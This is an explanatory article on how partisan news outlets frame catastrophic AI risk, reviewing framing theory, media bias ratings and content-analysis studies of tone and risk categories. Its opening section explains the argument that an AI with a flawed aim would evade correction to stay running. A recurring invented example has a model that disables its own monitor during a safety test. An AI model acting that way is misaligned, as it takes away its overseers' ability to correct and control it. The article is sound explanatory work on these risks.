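# Partisan and ideological framing of catastrophic AI risk in news coverage

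## What news framing is and what the argument over AI risk is about

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or deaths on a mass scale. News outlets of the left, centre and right have covered it for about a decade. They differ over how serious it is, who is to blame for it, and whether governments should slow AI down or leave it alone. Researchers study these differences mainly through content analysis, in which people or software systematically code a defined sample of texts. Their basic concepts (framing, agenda-setting, polarization, politicization) come from older research on politics and the press.

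### The claim and the camps

The usual argument for expecting a catastrophe begins with the several companies trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, including AI research. Engineers train such a system by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its aims line by line, and they have no reliable way to check what aims the training has produced. Nearly any aim is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on and has money and computing power, so a system with a slightly wrong aim would have reason to evade correction. If by then it is far more capable than the people overseeing it, they may lose control permanently. A catastrophe could also happen while people remain in control of the AI, if a person or a state used it to design a pathogen. Some doubters deny that machines of that ability are close, some deny that a trained system would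 persistently pursue aims of its own, and some accept both points but expect engineers to fix faults as they appear.

People who find the argument persuasive want governments to slow AI or regulate it for safety. They include campaigners for an outright halt, pioneers of the field such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and some heads of the companies that build AI systems. Critics often point out the company heads' involvement.

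Critics who stress present harms point to products already in use, such as hiring software that treats applicants unfairly, police surveillance, and chatbots that companies trained on other people's writing. Many of these critics, with the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru among the best known, make the distraction argument, which holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI does now. Some also argue that such talk advertises AI products by making them sound powerful. People can worry about present harms without accepting the distraction argument.

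Accelerationists, the most prominent of whom is the investor Marc Andreessen, believe companies should develop AI as fast as possible, with few or no legal limits. They argue that delay also harms people, such as patients whom faster science would have cured, and that a country that regulates AI gives the lead to a rival, usually China. In American politics, they often call for preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws.

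These camps do not match party lines well. American conservatives divide into a tech right, which favours fast AI development, and a populist right, which is hostile to large technology companies. On the left, people worried about human extinction and people worried about biased hiring software can support the same bill but disagree about why it matters.

### Frames

To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience (Entman, 1993, *Framing*). A writer can use a frame to do up to four things: define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgment and propose a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reporters treated a distant civil war as a problem, blamed communist rebels for it, judged it to be atheistic aggression and endorsed American support for the other side.

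In an invented example, a company called Halden AI announces that in a safety test its newest model switched off the program monitoring it, and that the release will come two months late. Halden also sells hiring software that job applicants have complained about. Three reporters write about the announcement.

| | Loss-of-control frame | Present-harm frame | Race frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | AI model disabled its own monitor | Halden talks up "rogue" AI as hiring complaints mount | Halden delay gives China two months |
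| Problem | People may be unable to oversee the next model | Halden's software treats applicants unfairly | America may lose its lead |
| Cause | Companies compete and test too late | Executives would rather discuss future machines than present ones | Nervous staff and the threat of regulation |
| Moral judgment | Reckless | Self-serving | Timid |
| Remedy | Compulsory outside testing, or a halt | Enforcement of discrimination law | Fewer rules, and federal preemption |
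| Missing from the story | The hiring complaints | What the model did in the test | What the model did, and the complaints |

Every version could be accurate, because writers can frame a story just by leaving things out. Entman thought that omissions may guide an audience as much as what is included. Someone who reads only the race version learns that a release is late but not why. If its reporter added a quotation from a safety researcher in the fourteenth paragraph, the frame would stay the same, because scattering opposing facts through a story is different from challenging its main interpretation.

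All three versions are also gloomy, so measuring the tone of coverage may not tell them apart. A count of negative words would give the loss-of-control story and the race story similar scores, though their writers want opposite laws. Entman complained that coders often count positive and negative messages and infer the dominant meaning from the total, without asking which messages stand out or how they fit together. Software now does much of this counting, faster and on far more articles, but his objection still applies.

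Framing can change decisions. Entman describes an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. Given a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the next experiment described the same options as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance that nobody would die, only 22 percent chose the certain one. News is a less controlled setting, because readers already have convictions and see competing versions of a story. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anybody.

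### Agenda-setting

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues the public thinks are important. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, distinguish it from framing, writing that prominent coverage makes a technology salient to audiences, while its presentation as an opportunity or a threat may affect what they think of it. For the Halden story, the agenda-setting question is how many outlets put it on the front page and for how long.

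McCombs describes the usual test of agenda-setting in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*. Researchers rank issues by how much coverage they received over some weeks, rank them again by the answers to a poll question such as Gallup's "What is the most important problem facing this country today?", and correlate the two rankings. In the original study, during the 1968 presidential election, voters' answers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, closely matched the previous month's news. The vast majority of later comparisons gave correlations of +0.50 or higher.

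The effect varies considerably with the audience. McCombs says people have a "need for orientation" when they find a topic relevant and feel unsure about it. The correlation with television's ranking of issues was +0.05 among people with a low need and +0.55 among people with a high need. Even enormous coverage can fail if the public considers it irrelevant, as when most Americans refused to judge President Clinton's performance in office by the Lewinsky scandal. Few people feel sure about AI catastrophe, so on McCombs's account the effect of covering it depends largely on whether they think it is relevant to them.

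### Polarization and politicization

Polarization is a growing distance between the positions of opposed political groups on an issue. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, argued that the word refers to the extent of disagreement, not how people express it. They also distinguished polarization as a state (how far apart opinions are) from polarization as a process (whether they are moving apart), and proposed four ways to look for it.

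Suppose pollsters ask whether the government should halt models like Halden's, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Dispersion is the spread of the answers, measured by the variance, s² = Σ(x − x̄)²/N. If half the public answers 1 and half answers 5, the variance is 4. If half answers 2 and half answers 4, it is 1. Bimodality is the clustering of answers into separate camps with few people in between. DiMaggio and colleagues measured it by kurtosis, k = Σ(x − x̄)⁴/(N·s⁴) − 3, which is 0 for a normal distribution and approaches −2 as the public splits into two equal camps. Both invented polls have a kurtosis of −2, because kurtosis reflects the empty middle but not the distance between the camps.

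Neither number shows whether the split is partisan. If Democrats and Republicans each divide evenly between the two camps, knowing someone's party doesn't help predict their answer. Partisan conflict requires a link between opinions and group identities, which DiMaggio and colleagues call consolidation. The conflict becomes harder to settle when people's opinions on different issues are correlated, so that a view on abortion predicts a view on halting AI. They call this constraint. An elite cue is a position that a politician or party leader takes and supporters use as a guide to their own. Such cues can produce both consolidation and constraint quite quickly.

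Politicization is the process by which an issue becomes politically contested. The concept comes to AI research from the study of the European Union. The political scientist Pieter de Wilde, writing about European integration in 2011, defined it as an increase in the polarization of opinions, interests or values and in the extent to which people advance them publicly towards the making of policy. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, drew on de Wilde and on the older political scientist E. E. Schattschneider to set three conditions:

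- Opposed positions: political groups take different sides on the issue.
- Intensity of coverage: the media report on it enough to make it visible.
- Public resonance: people regard it as relevant.

The Halden story would meet none of these conditions if only technology reporters covered it, for a day and in much the same terms. It would meet all of them if it led the news for weeks, the two parties demanded opposite laws, and voters began to name AI among their main concerns. For the last condition, scholars of the EU also tend to look for a growing number of people and organizations that follow the dispute or join it. They have found that parliaments and newspapers can argue loudly about a subject while most citizens stay out of it, so news texts alone cannot show that an issue has become politicized.

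Researchers apply the scheme loosely to AI. Allaham and colleagues consider the intensity condition met because several studies found a sharp rise in AI coverage. But that rise includes everything from chatbots to share prices, and extinction can be a minor part of it. In a companion study of news from 27 countries, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) listed existential risks fifth among six categories of risk in the coverage.

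They also allow that a difference in topics may count as polarization. But if left-leaning outlets write mostly about jobs and right-leaning outlets mostly about fraud, they have not taken opposed positions by the standard of DiMaggio and colleagues. The outlets' readers might well agree on both problems.

A narrower usage is common in research on climate news. Chinn, Hart and Soroka, in *Politicization and Polarization in Climate Change News Content, 1985-2017*, call coverage politicized when political actors appear in it more and scientists less. A story can be politicized by that measure even if every politician in it agrees.

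### How raters label news outlets

Researchers who compare left-leaning and right-leaning news coverage need to classify outlets, and most use ratings from a rating body. An outlet rating is a label such as left, left-center or right. Many of these labels come from two American raters, AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check, which use quite different methods.

AllSides rates news outlets for bias using panels of six to nine people, with equal numbers from the left, centre and right. Panelists read an outlet's online work separately, compare notes, and then each rate it from −6 (furthest left) to +6 (furthest right). AllSides averages the ratings within each political group and then across the groups, but the panel can override the result if it unanimously agrees on another figure. AllSides also runs blind surveys, in which ordinary Americans judge content without knowing who published it. It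 uses no formal scoring rubric and says there is no "accurate" measure of media bias.

Media Bias/Fact Check rates outlets with a formula described in its *Methodology*. Reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories, then score the outlet from −10 to +10 on its economic outlook (35 percent of the weight), social values (35 percent), balance of straight news (15 percent) and editorial bias (15 percent). In the site's worked example, an outlet scores −2.5 on economics, −7.5 on social values, −5 on news balance and 0 on editorials. The weighted total is about −4.3, which the site labels Left-Center.

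Seventy percent of the score reflects an outlet's general outlook on matters such as taxes, abortion and immigration, and none of the four counts is about technology. So when a researcher reports that "right" outlets cover AI in a certain way, the label itself is not evidence of where those outlets stand on AI. This is a strength for some purposes, because the label and the AI coverage are measured separately.

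The two raters agree on many large outlets. AllSides' *Media Bias* rates Reuters Center and CNN's website Lean Left. Media Bias/Fact Check lists Reuters as an example of a Least Biased source, and its rating for CNN was left-center in December 2024, according to InfluenceWatch's *Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC)*. AllSides (2025) confirmed The Atlantic as Left and TheBlaze as Right. The outlet counts come from Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* for July 2026.

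| Class | AllSides: range and examples | Media Bias/Fact Check: range and examples | Outlets in the Media Bias/Fact Check class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −6 to −3: The Guardian, The Atlantic | −10 to −5 | 939 |
| Lean Left, or Left-Center | −2.99 to −1: Associated Press, Washington Post, CNN | −4.9 to −2: CNN | 2,267 |
| Center, or Least Biased | −0.99 to +0.99: Reuters, The Hill, Newsweek | −1.9 to +1.9: Reuters | 3,426 |
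| Lean Right, or Right-Center | +1 to +2.99: Washington Examiner, The Epoch Times | +2 to +4.9: Wall Street Journal | 2,019 |
| Right | +3 to +6: New York Post (news), Newsmax, TheBlaze | +5 to +10: Fox News | 2,153 |

A single label for a whole newspaper can hide the difference between its news and its opinion pages, as it does for the Wall Street Journal. AllSides rates the Journal's news Center in *Wall Street Journal (News)* and its opinion Lean Right in *Wall Street Journal (Opinion)*. Ad Fontes Media's *Fact or Opinion?* also finds a wide gap, with the Journal's news almost exactly in the middle and its opinion articles close to the border of "strong right". But Media Bias/Fact Check's *Wall Street Journal* gives the whole paper one score, +4.2, or Right-Center, and explains it as low-bias reporting combined with a strongly right-wing editorial stance. So a Journal news report about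 an AI safety test counts as centre coverage in a study that uses AllSides and as right-leaning coverage in one that uses Media Bias/Fact Check. The New York Times has a milder split, with news at Lean Left and opinion at Left.

A left-right scale also hides differences within each side. In August 2025, 543 respondents to a blind survey rated the Journal's opinion pages Lean Left on average. Three months later, an AllSides panel rated them Lean Right, describing them as pro-free-market and anti-populist. AllSides suggested that people further to the right may see establishment conservatism as centrist or even left-leaning. This is a serious limitation for AI, because the tech right and the populist right disagree with each other but the scale labels both as right.

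Outlets' labels also change. AllSides (2026) moved The Bulwark, a politics site, from Lean Right to Left after a single review, in which panelists objected mainly to articles about Donald Trump. Applying today's labels to articles from 2016 will misclassify some outlets. Media Bias/Fact Check changed its method in January 2025 for new reviews and re-reviews. It says its scale is still tailored primarily to American politics, which matters when researchers use it to classify newspapers in London or Delhi.

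Researchers cause some of the distortion through their choice of which outlets to keep. In their 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues dropped outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check classes as questionable, conspiratorial, pro-science or satirical, because those classes describe reliability or type of content more than politics. This is sensible, but it probably removes more of the right-leaning press than of the left-leaning press. Media Bias/Fact Check gives its low-credibility rating to 1,231 right-leaning sources and 527 left-leaning ones, and its methodology page presents Fox News as both right-biased and questionable. The right-leaning outlets that remain may be more conventional than the ones many conservatives read.

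### A short timeline

In January 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed an open letter calling for research to keep AI safe and beneficial, and that July a second letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Nguyen and Hekman analysed 3,098 articles from The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo and found that AI coverage grew rapidly in the mid-2010s and became more critical over time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks AI was widely discussed. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. Days later he signed his own order, aimed at removing barriers to American AI development. A new round of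 public warnings followed in September 2026.

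## Whether liberal or conservative outlets are more negative about AI

Between 2019 and 2021, liberal outlets in the United States and Britain wrote about AI more negatively than conservative ones and expressed more concern about racial and gender bias in AI systems. Evidence from after the release of ChatGPT is mixed. These findings concern AI coverage in general, most of which has little to do with extinction.

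### The gap in tone

The most direct comparison is *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Angela Yi, Shreyans Goenka and Mario Pandelaere of Virginia Tech. Dolan (2023), in *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence than conservative media*, reports that the researchers took 7,840 English-language articles from the news database Factiva. Every article mentioned "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence", appeared between 25 May 2019 and 25 May 2021, and came from an outlet that AllSides had rated. The liberal outlets included The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Guardian. The conservative ones included The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post and the Daily Mail.

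A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) then scored the emotional tone of each article. According to Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI may have everything to do with political ideology*, the score is the percentage of positive emotion words minus the percentage of negative ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. A 500-word article with 10 positive words and 20 negative ones would get 2 − 4 = −2 before the conversion. Liberal outlets had the more negative tone, even after the researchers controlled for other features of the articles, such as how analytical and authentic the writing was.

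Neither account gives the size of the gap, and even a very small gap can be statistically significant in a sample this large. If the articles had been split evenly between the two sides and independent of each other, a gap of less than a twentieth of a standard deviation would have been significant at the usual 5 percent level. Articles from the same newspaper resemble each other, so the reliability of a comparison between two political groups depends more on the number of newspapers in each group than on the number of articles they published.

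The choice of newspapers may account for part of the gap. The Wall Street Journal is a business newspaper whose news pages AllSides rates Center, and business stories about AI tend to be favourable even in liberal newspapers. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) hand-coded 399 articles, most from The New York Times. It found 51 business stories that mentioned only benefits, compared with about 34 expected by chance, and 15 that mentioned only risks, compared with about 32 expected. A conservative group that includes the Journal could therefore seem more positive about AI than a liberal group even if politics had no effect on how either reported it.

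### Why liberal outlets were more negative

Yi and colleagues tested whether the gap between liberal and conservative outlets arose because liberal outlets worried more about AI magnifying social biases, about privacy, or about unemployment. Using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups operates through a third variable, they found that only concern about social bias explained the gap.

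Suppose, with invented numbers, that liberal articles score 10 points lower on tone than conservative ones. Suppose also that 40 percent of liberal articles and 20 percent of conservative ones discuss social bias, and that on each side, articles discussing it score 30 points lower than those that don't. The extra attention to bias then accounts for 0.2 × 30 = 6 of the 10 points, and the other 4 have some other source. In symbols, c = ab + c′, where c is the total gap, a is the difference between the groups in the mediator (here, discussion of social bias), b is the mediator's association with tone within each group, and c′ is the remainder.

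If liberal and conservative outlets discuss a concern equally often, *a* is zero and the concern cannot explain any of the gap, however negative the articles about it are. The results for privacy and unemployment therefore don't mean that newspapers ignored those subjects or covered them positively.

Mediation analysis cannot prove that concern about bias caused the negative tone. Reporters who already distrust technology companies may choose more stories about discrimination and also write more harshly about everything else those companies do. Reporters were not randomly assigned to write about bias, so the data would look much the same either way. The measures of concern about bias and tone may also overlap. If the software counts "prejudice" as a negative emotion word, an article about prejudice will score as more negative even if its author is hopeful about fixing the problem.

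The researchers also compared coverage from the year before and the year after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, on 25 May 2020. This was a somewhat better test of whether concern about social bias makes AI coverage more negative, because the murder made social bias a national subject without changing anything about AI. Coverage did become more negative after the murder. According to Dolan, the effect reached outlets across the political spectrum.

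But those two years also differed in other ways. The second included most of the first year of the pandemic and a presidential election. OpenAI also released GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, three days after Floyd's death. *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, used LIWC to compare American outlets' tone in the 30 days before and after that release. The trend in tone turned downwards by 0.042 standard deviations a day in left-leaning outlets and 0.046 in right-leaning ones.

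Paluch was looking for an effect of GPT-3, but these 60 days nearly match the month before and the month after the murder. Few people outside technical circles were discussing GPT-3 at the time, so the murder and the protests that followed are the more likely cause. The nearly equal falls on the left and right fit Dolan's description and suggest that, at least in the first month, the protests made AI coverage more negative without widening the partisan gap.

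### Britain, South Korea and the Netherlands

British news outlets were already divided along similar lines in 2018. Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined 760 articles about AI that six mainstream outlets published over eight months. Right-leaning outlets emphasized economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasized ethical issues, identified in the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* as discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy.

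This is a difference in topics, and a story about geopolitics can be as grim as one about discrimination. It does make the explanation by Yi and colleagues more plausible, because left-leaning outlets also paid more attention to bias in this separate sample, which predates Floyd's death. Both sides also relied heavily on companies for their stories. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, reports that nearly 60 percent of the articles followed from an industry product, initiative or announcement, and that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

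Five years later, a study of British headlines found little sign of a partisan divide. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, sorted 671 headlines from January to May 2023 into themes. The largest theme, "Impending Danger", covered warnings of severe harm to come and made up 37 percent of the headlines. A smaller one, "Negative Capabilities", covered misuse of AI and failures that had already happened. The table uses the study's counts and political labels, which come from a survey of readers. The last column adds the two themes together.

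| Newspaper | Leaning | Headlines | Impending Danger | Negative Capabilities | Either theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | Left | 97 | 31 | 14 | 46% |
| The Independent | Centre | 166 | 54 | 32 | 52% |
| Daily Star | Centre | 42 | 21 | 5 | 62% |
| The Times | Right | 109 | 51 | 0 | 47% |
| The Telegraph | Right | 132 | 45 | 14 | 45% |
| Daily Mail | Right | 33 | 9 | 7 | 48% |

The Guardian and the three right-wing newspapers published almost exactly the same share of negative headlines, but the mix differed slightly. Warnings of danger made up 32 percent of the Guardian's headlines and about 38 percent of the right-wing papers', while actual failures and misuse made up 14 percent and 8 percent, respectively. The sample included only 97 Guardian headlines, so the gap in warnings could easily be due to chance. It is also smaller than the gap between The Times and The Telegraph,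 which are both right-wing.

Roe and Perkins suggest that they may have missed the polarization Brennen found because their sample was smaller and covered a shorter time. They also coded only headlines, which newspapers write to attract readers and can be more alarming than the articles. The five months they studied were also unusual, because the number of AI headlines rose from 38 in January to 195 in May, and newspapers of every leaning spent much of that time reporting the same events, such as the head of OpenAI telling American senators that AI needed regulation.

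In South Korea, the split persisted after ChatGPT's release. Chang (2024), in *Does the Media's Partisanship Influence News Coverage on Artificial Intelligence Issues?*, compared the conservative newspaper Chosun Ilbo with the progressive Hankyoreh. According to *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds* (Dolan, 2025), Chang collected 684 articles from the seven months after the release, and two coders classified the 584 that were substantially about AI. Chosun Ilbo mostly used a "development" frame, which stresses growth and a better quality of life, while Hankyoreh was more likely to use a "crisis" frame, which stresses risks and ethical problems.

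The study compares only one newspaper on each side, so its result could reflect differences other than politics, such as the papers' business coverage or the interests of particular reporters. But people read and classified the articles, so the result does not depend on counting emotion words. The study is the best evidence that the pattern Yi and colleagues found is not specific to English-language newspapers or to American arguments about race.

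*Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Press* (Vergeer, 2020) studied AI articles in every newspaper in the Netherlands from 2000 to 2018. Different types of newspaper preferred different topics, and religious newspapers published less about AI than others did. Positive and negative sentiment stayed in balance throughout, even as coverage grew quickly from 2014. The study is only weak evidence about a left-right gap, because a newspaper's type is not the same as its political leaning.

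### How tone has changed since 2009

Chuan and colleagues found that before 2015, when American news articles about AI were still rare, most were positive or mixed. Across the full study period, 2009 to September 2018, 53 percent of articles discussed a benefit and 48 percent discussed a risk. Negative articles became more common as the total grew, especially in 2018. The share of articles that touched on ethics rose from 8 percent in 2017 to 27 percent in 2018.

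Nguyen and Hekman found the same drift in articles up to May 2021. Average sentiment scores were −0.15 for The New York Times, −0.02 for The Guardian, +0.08 for Wired and +0.32 for Gizmodo. These differences are modest compared with the variation among articles within each outlet, whose scores had a standard deviation of roughly 1. Nguyen and Hekman suggest that the two newspapers may be more critical because they lean left. But Wired and Gizmodo are technology magazines whose readers like technology, which would explain the difference equally well. The sample included no right-leaning newspaper, so the data cannot show which explanation is correct.

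The other early American study also included few articles from conservative newspapers. Chuan and colleagues searched five newspapers and found 1,475 articles in The New York Times but only 14 in the New York Post. The claim that American coverage became more critical before ChatGPT is therefore based largely on liberal newspapers.

"More critical" is relative to a positive starting point. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies of AI news and, as Nielsen reports, found that most described "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) similarly summarizes an analysis by Colin Garvey and Chandler Maskal, in which stories kept promoting technological progress while mentioning inequality, surveillance and bias more often. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found a generally cautious tone in a sample of three elite American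 dailies, but a more positive one when the only people discussing a product were its developers or vendors.

Paluch provides the longest comparison of left and right, using 14,752 news and magazine articles published by 14 American outlets between 2018 and 2024. Tone fell by 0.031 standard deviations a year, or about a fifth of a standard deviation over the seven years. The decline was similar in left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Paluch compared trends and did not estimate which side was more negative on average. If liberal outlets were already more negative in 2018, these results give no reason to think the gap had closed or widened much by 2024.

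In the month after ChatGPT's release, however, the trend in tone turned upwards by 0.018 standard deviations a day in left-leaning outlets and downwards by 0.034 in right-leaning ones, the opposite of what one would expect from the earlier studies. But Paluch's 30-day estimates, including those for GPT-3, are shaky and deserve much less weight than the seven-year trend. Using the same method, Paluch estimates that the trend in centrist outlets turned downwards by 0.258 standard deviations a day after the release of GPT-1 in 2018. Over 30 days, that would put them almost eight standard deviations below their earlier path, even though Paluch had already dropped every article more than three standard deviations from the average.

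### Why negative tone is a poor guide to coverage of extinction

Most of the negativity in these studies was about risks other than catastrophe. Yi and colleagues traced the partisan gap to concern about social bias. Of the 3,098 articles that Nguyen and Hekman analysed, 931 mentioned biased data or discrimination, 756 mentioned surveillance, 621 mentioned cybercrime or cyberwar, and 279 mentioned disinformation. Their software searched only for those four risks, so an article about human extinction would have counted as mentioning a risk only if it also raised one of the four. The risks that Chuan and colleagues found most often were the technology's shortcomings, job losses and threats to privacy.

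The search terms bring in many stories unrelated to catastrophic risk. "Algorithm", one of the two terms that Yi and colleagues used, appears in stories about social media feeds, credit scores and police software. Facial recognition also counts as AI and attracts criticism of its own. *Recognize the bias?* (2024) analysed 451 articles about it from 23 American outlets and found recurring frames that included privacy, surveillance and bias. A newspaper that campaigned against police use of facial recognition would look very negative about AI, regardless of how it covered the risk of machines escaping human control.

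Even the association between an outlet's politics and its coverage of AI bias can change. Allaham and colleagues later found that right-leaning outlets reported discrimination and toxicity risks more than left-leaning outlets did.

Counting emotion words can also give a misleading measure of how negative an article is about AI. "Users hate the ugly new chatbot and its annoying voice" has three obviously negative words, while "Some researchers think AI will leave no human alive by 2100" has none. Science reporters often write about terrible possibilities in a flat, careful style, so their articles about extinction may score as neutral. The program also scores the whole text rather than its attitude to AI, so it counts an angry column in favour of faster AI development as negative.

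Paluch counted hopeful and fearful words about the future separately from general tone, using a different dictionary. Between 2018 and 2024, the balance of these words became more hopeful while the general tone became more negative. Because extinction is a claim about the future, a reader who looked only at the tone score might wrongly conclude that newspapers had become more worried about it.

The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms further weakens the link between negative coverage of AI and concern about catastrophe. A writer who accepts it may attack AI companies over biased hiring software and dismiss extinction in the same article. That article would lower the outlet's tone score and give readers a reason not to worry about catastrophe. The most negative outlet could therefore also be the most sceptical of catastrophic AI risk.

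Hand coding can avoid some of these mistakes, but only if the categories are narrow enough. Roe and Perkins put both "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk" and a headline about Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation" under Impending Danger, so their 37 percent is not an estimate of how often British headlines mentioned extinction. Chang's crisis frame is even broader. According to Dolan, it covered privacy, job losses, misinformation and growing dependence on AI.

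Chuan and colleagues treated threats to human existence as a separate category and rated how specifically each article discussed the risks it mentioned. Articles were fairly specific about job losses, privacy and misuse, but vague about threats to human existence. A broader "threat" category was the main topic of only 34 of the 399 articles.

Later coverage made the danger more vivid, often by analogy. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. All three compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and presented its arrival as inevitable but its course as uncertain, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. A tone score would count such a comparison as a few more negative words, just as it would a complaint about a faulty chatbot.

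## Which AI risks outlets on the left and right report

Between 2022 and 2024, English-language news outlets seldom mentioned existential risk, even in articles about the harms of AI. Outlets rated right mentioned it slightly more often than outlets rated left. In the United States, the two sides differed more in how often they mentioned discrimination, misuse and economic harm. These findings come from the two 2025 studies by Allaham and colleagues, one covering 27 countries and the other six. Both counted the kinds of harm mentioned in AI coverage, while the studies of tone that Dolan and others describe measured how negative the coverage was.

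### From a keyword search to a count of harms

Both studies took their articles from GDELT, a database of online news from around the world. The researchers searched it for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of about 40 terms, such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake", "facial recognition" and "driverless car". They kept only articles from outlets on an existing list of national news sources, which removed company blogs and press-release sites. They then used a program to try to download each article, but most downloads failed because the article was behind a paywall or had disappeared.

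The researchers used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o for most of the reading. It first classified articles by whether they described any effect of an AI system, good or bad. It then summarized each harm in one sentence and assigned each summary to one risk category. The researchers took outlets' political ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. For each group of outlets, they calculated the share of articles that reported at least one harm in a given category.

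| Stage | 27-country study | Six-country study |
|---|---|---|
| Links found through GDELT | 1,218,058 | 921,057 |
| Links to listed national news outlets | 235,636 | 178,172 |
| Links to outlets with a usable political rating | 163,314 | (rated American outlets only, at the end) |
| Articles downloaded | 42,853 | 31,252 |
| Articles describing an effect of AI | 32,439 | 20,935 |
| Articles reporting a harm | 16,312 | 12,385 |
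| Separate harms summarized | 47,731 | 36,793 |

The percentages in both studies are shares of the articles that report a harm, which are well under half of the AI articles downloaded.

The method measures whether a risk appears in an article, not how the article frames it. In the invented story about Halden AI, whose model switched off the program monitoring it, GPT-4o might extract "people may be unable to oversee future models" from the loss-of-control version and label it an existential risk. But if the reporter of the present-harm version added a sentence mocking the fear of rogue machines, GPT-4o might give that sentence the same label, because the researchers asked it to list harms, not to record whether the writer believed in them. A warning in the fourteenth paragraph counts as much as one in the headline. GPT-4o might extract no harms from the race version, because losing a lead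 to China isn't a harm done by an AI system.

### Existential risk in 27 countries

For the larger study, the researchers started from a list of AI risks drawn from eight government and 16 company policies. The list had no category for human extinction, so they added one after finding the subject in the news. They defined it as the potential extinction of humanity or collapse of civilization because of AI.

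Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in 7.2 percent of the 16,312 articles that reported harms. That is about 1,180 articles, or 2.8 percent of all the AI articles they downloaded. Societal risks, such as job losses, deception and election interference, appeared in 50.6 percent of the harm-reporting articles, and legal and rights-related risks, such as lost privacy and discrimination, in 32.9 percent. Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories, but this overstates its prominence because the researchers had dropped six others that GPT-4o identified poorly. Among all 12 categories it ranked ninth, with 1,647 of the 47,731 harms counted.

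These numbers are evidence against the idea that talk of extinction has crowded present harms out of the news. *Disappointment or hype?* similarly found that three elite American dailies emphasized current impacts over speculative futures. Talk of extinction could still distract politicians or research funders from present harms, since they may pay more attention to a few prominent warnings than to the average article.

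The category is also narrower than catastrophic AI risk. If an article warned that a chatbot could help terrorists build a biological weapon, GPT-4o was supposed to classify the harm as "content safety", along with hate speech and sexual images.

Existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of articles from outlets rated right and 6.8 percent of articles from outlets rated left. The researchers report no significance test for this 2.3-point gap. If the articles were independent, each group would need about 1,060 of them for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

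Geography may explain part of the gap. Existential risk appeared in 9.0 percent of European articles and 6.7 percent of North American ones. In Europe, right-rated outlets supplied 12.1 percent of the articles and left-rated outlets only 2.5 percent, while in North America left-rated outlets supplied more than right-rated ones. If half of the right-rated articles were European and half North American, and politics made no difference within either region, existential risk would appear in about 7.9 percent of right-rated articles, which is nearly halfway from 6.8 to 9.1 percent. For North America, Allaham and colleagues list societal and legal risks, but not existential risk, as the ones right-rated outlets emphasized.

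The figures for smaller regions are too unreliable to settle the question. In Oceania, 23.1 percent of right-rated articles covered existential risk and 61.5 percent covered societal risks, which match three and eight articles out of 13. In Asia, right-rated outlets also led on existential risk, but they contributed only 25 articles.

### What American outlets reported

For the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues used a different list of risks, the seven broad categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines dozens of earlier lists. They compared outlets by political rating only in the United States, where they had 7,893 articles from 69 outlets. (Their tables give 7,983, which is probably correct, but the difference is too small to matter here.) The table shows the four categories for which they state shares for both left and right outlets, with margins calculated from those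 shares.

| Risk category | Rated right | Rated left | Gap (right minus left) | Margin of error on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 43.1% | 36.2% | +6.9 points | ±5.5 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 36.1% | 24.9% | +11.2 points | ±5.2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 25.7% | 36.7% | −11.0 points | ±5.0 |
| Misinformation | 20.8% | 21.6% | −0.8 points | ±4.5 |

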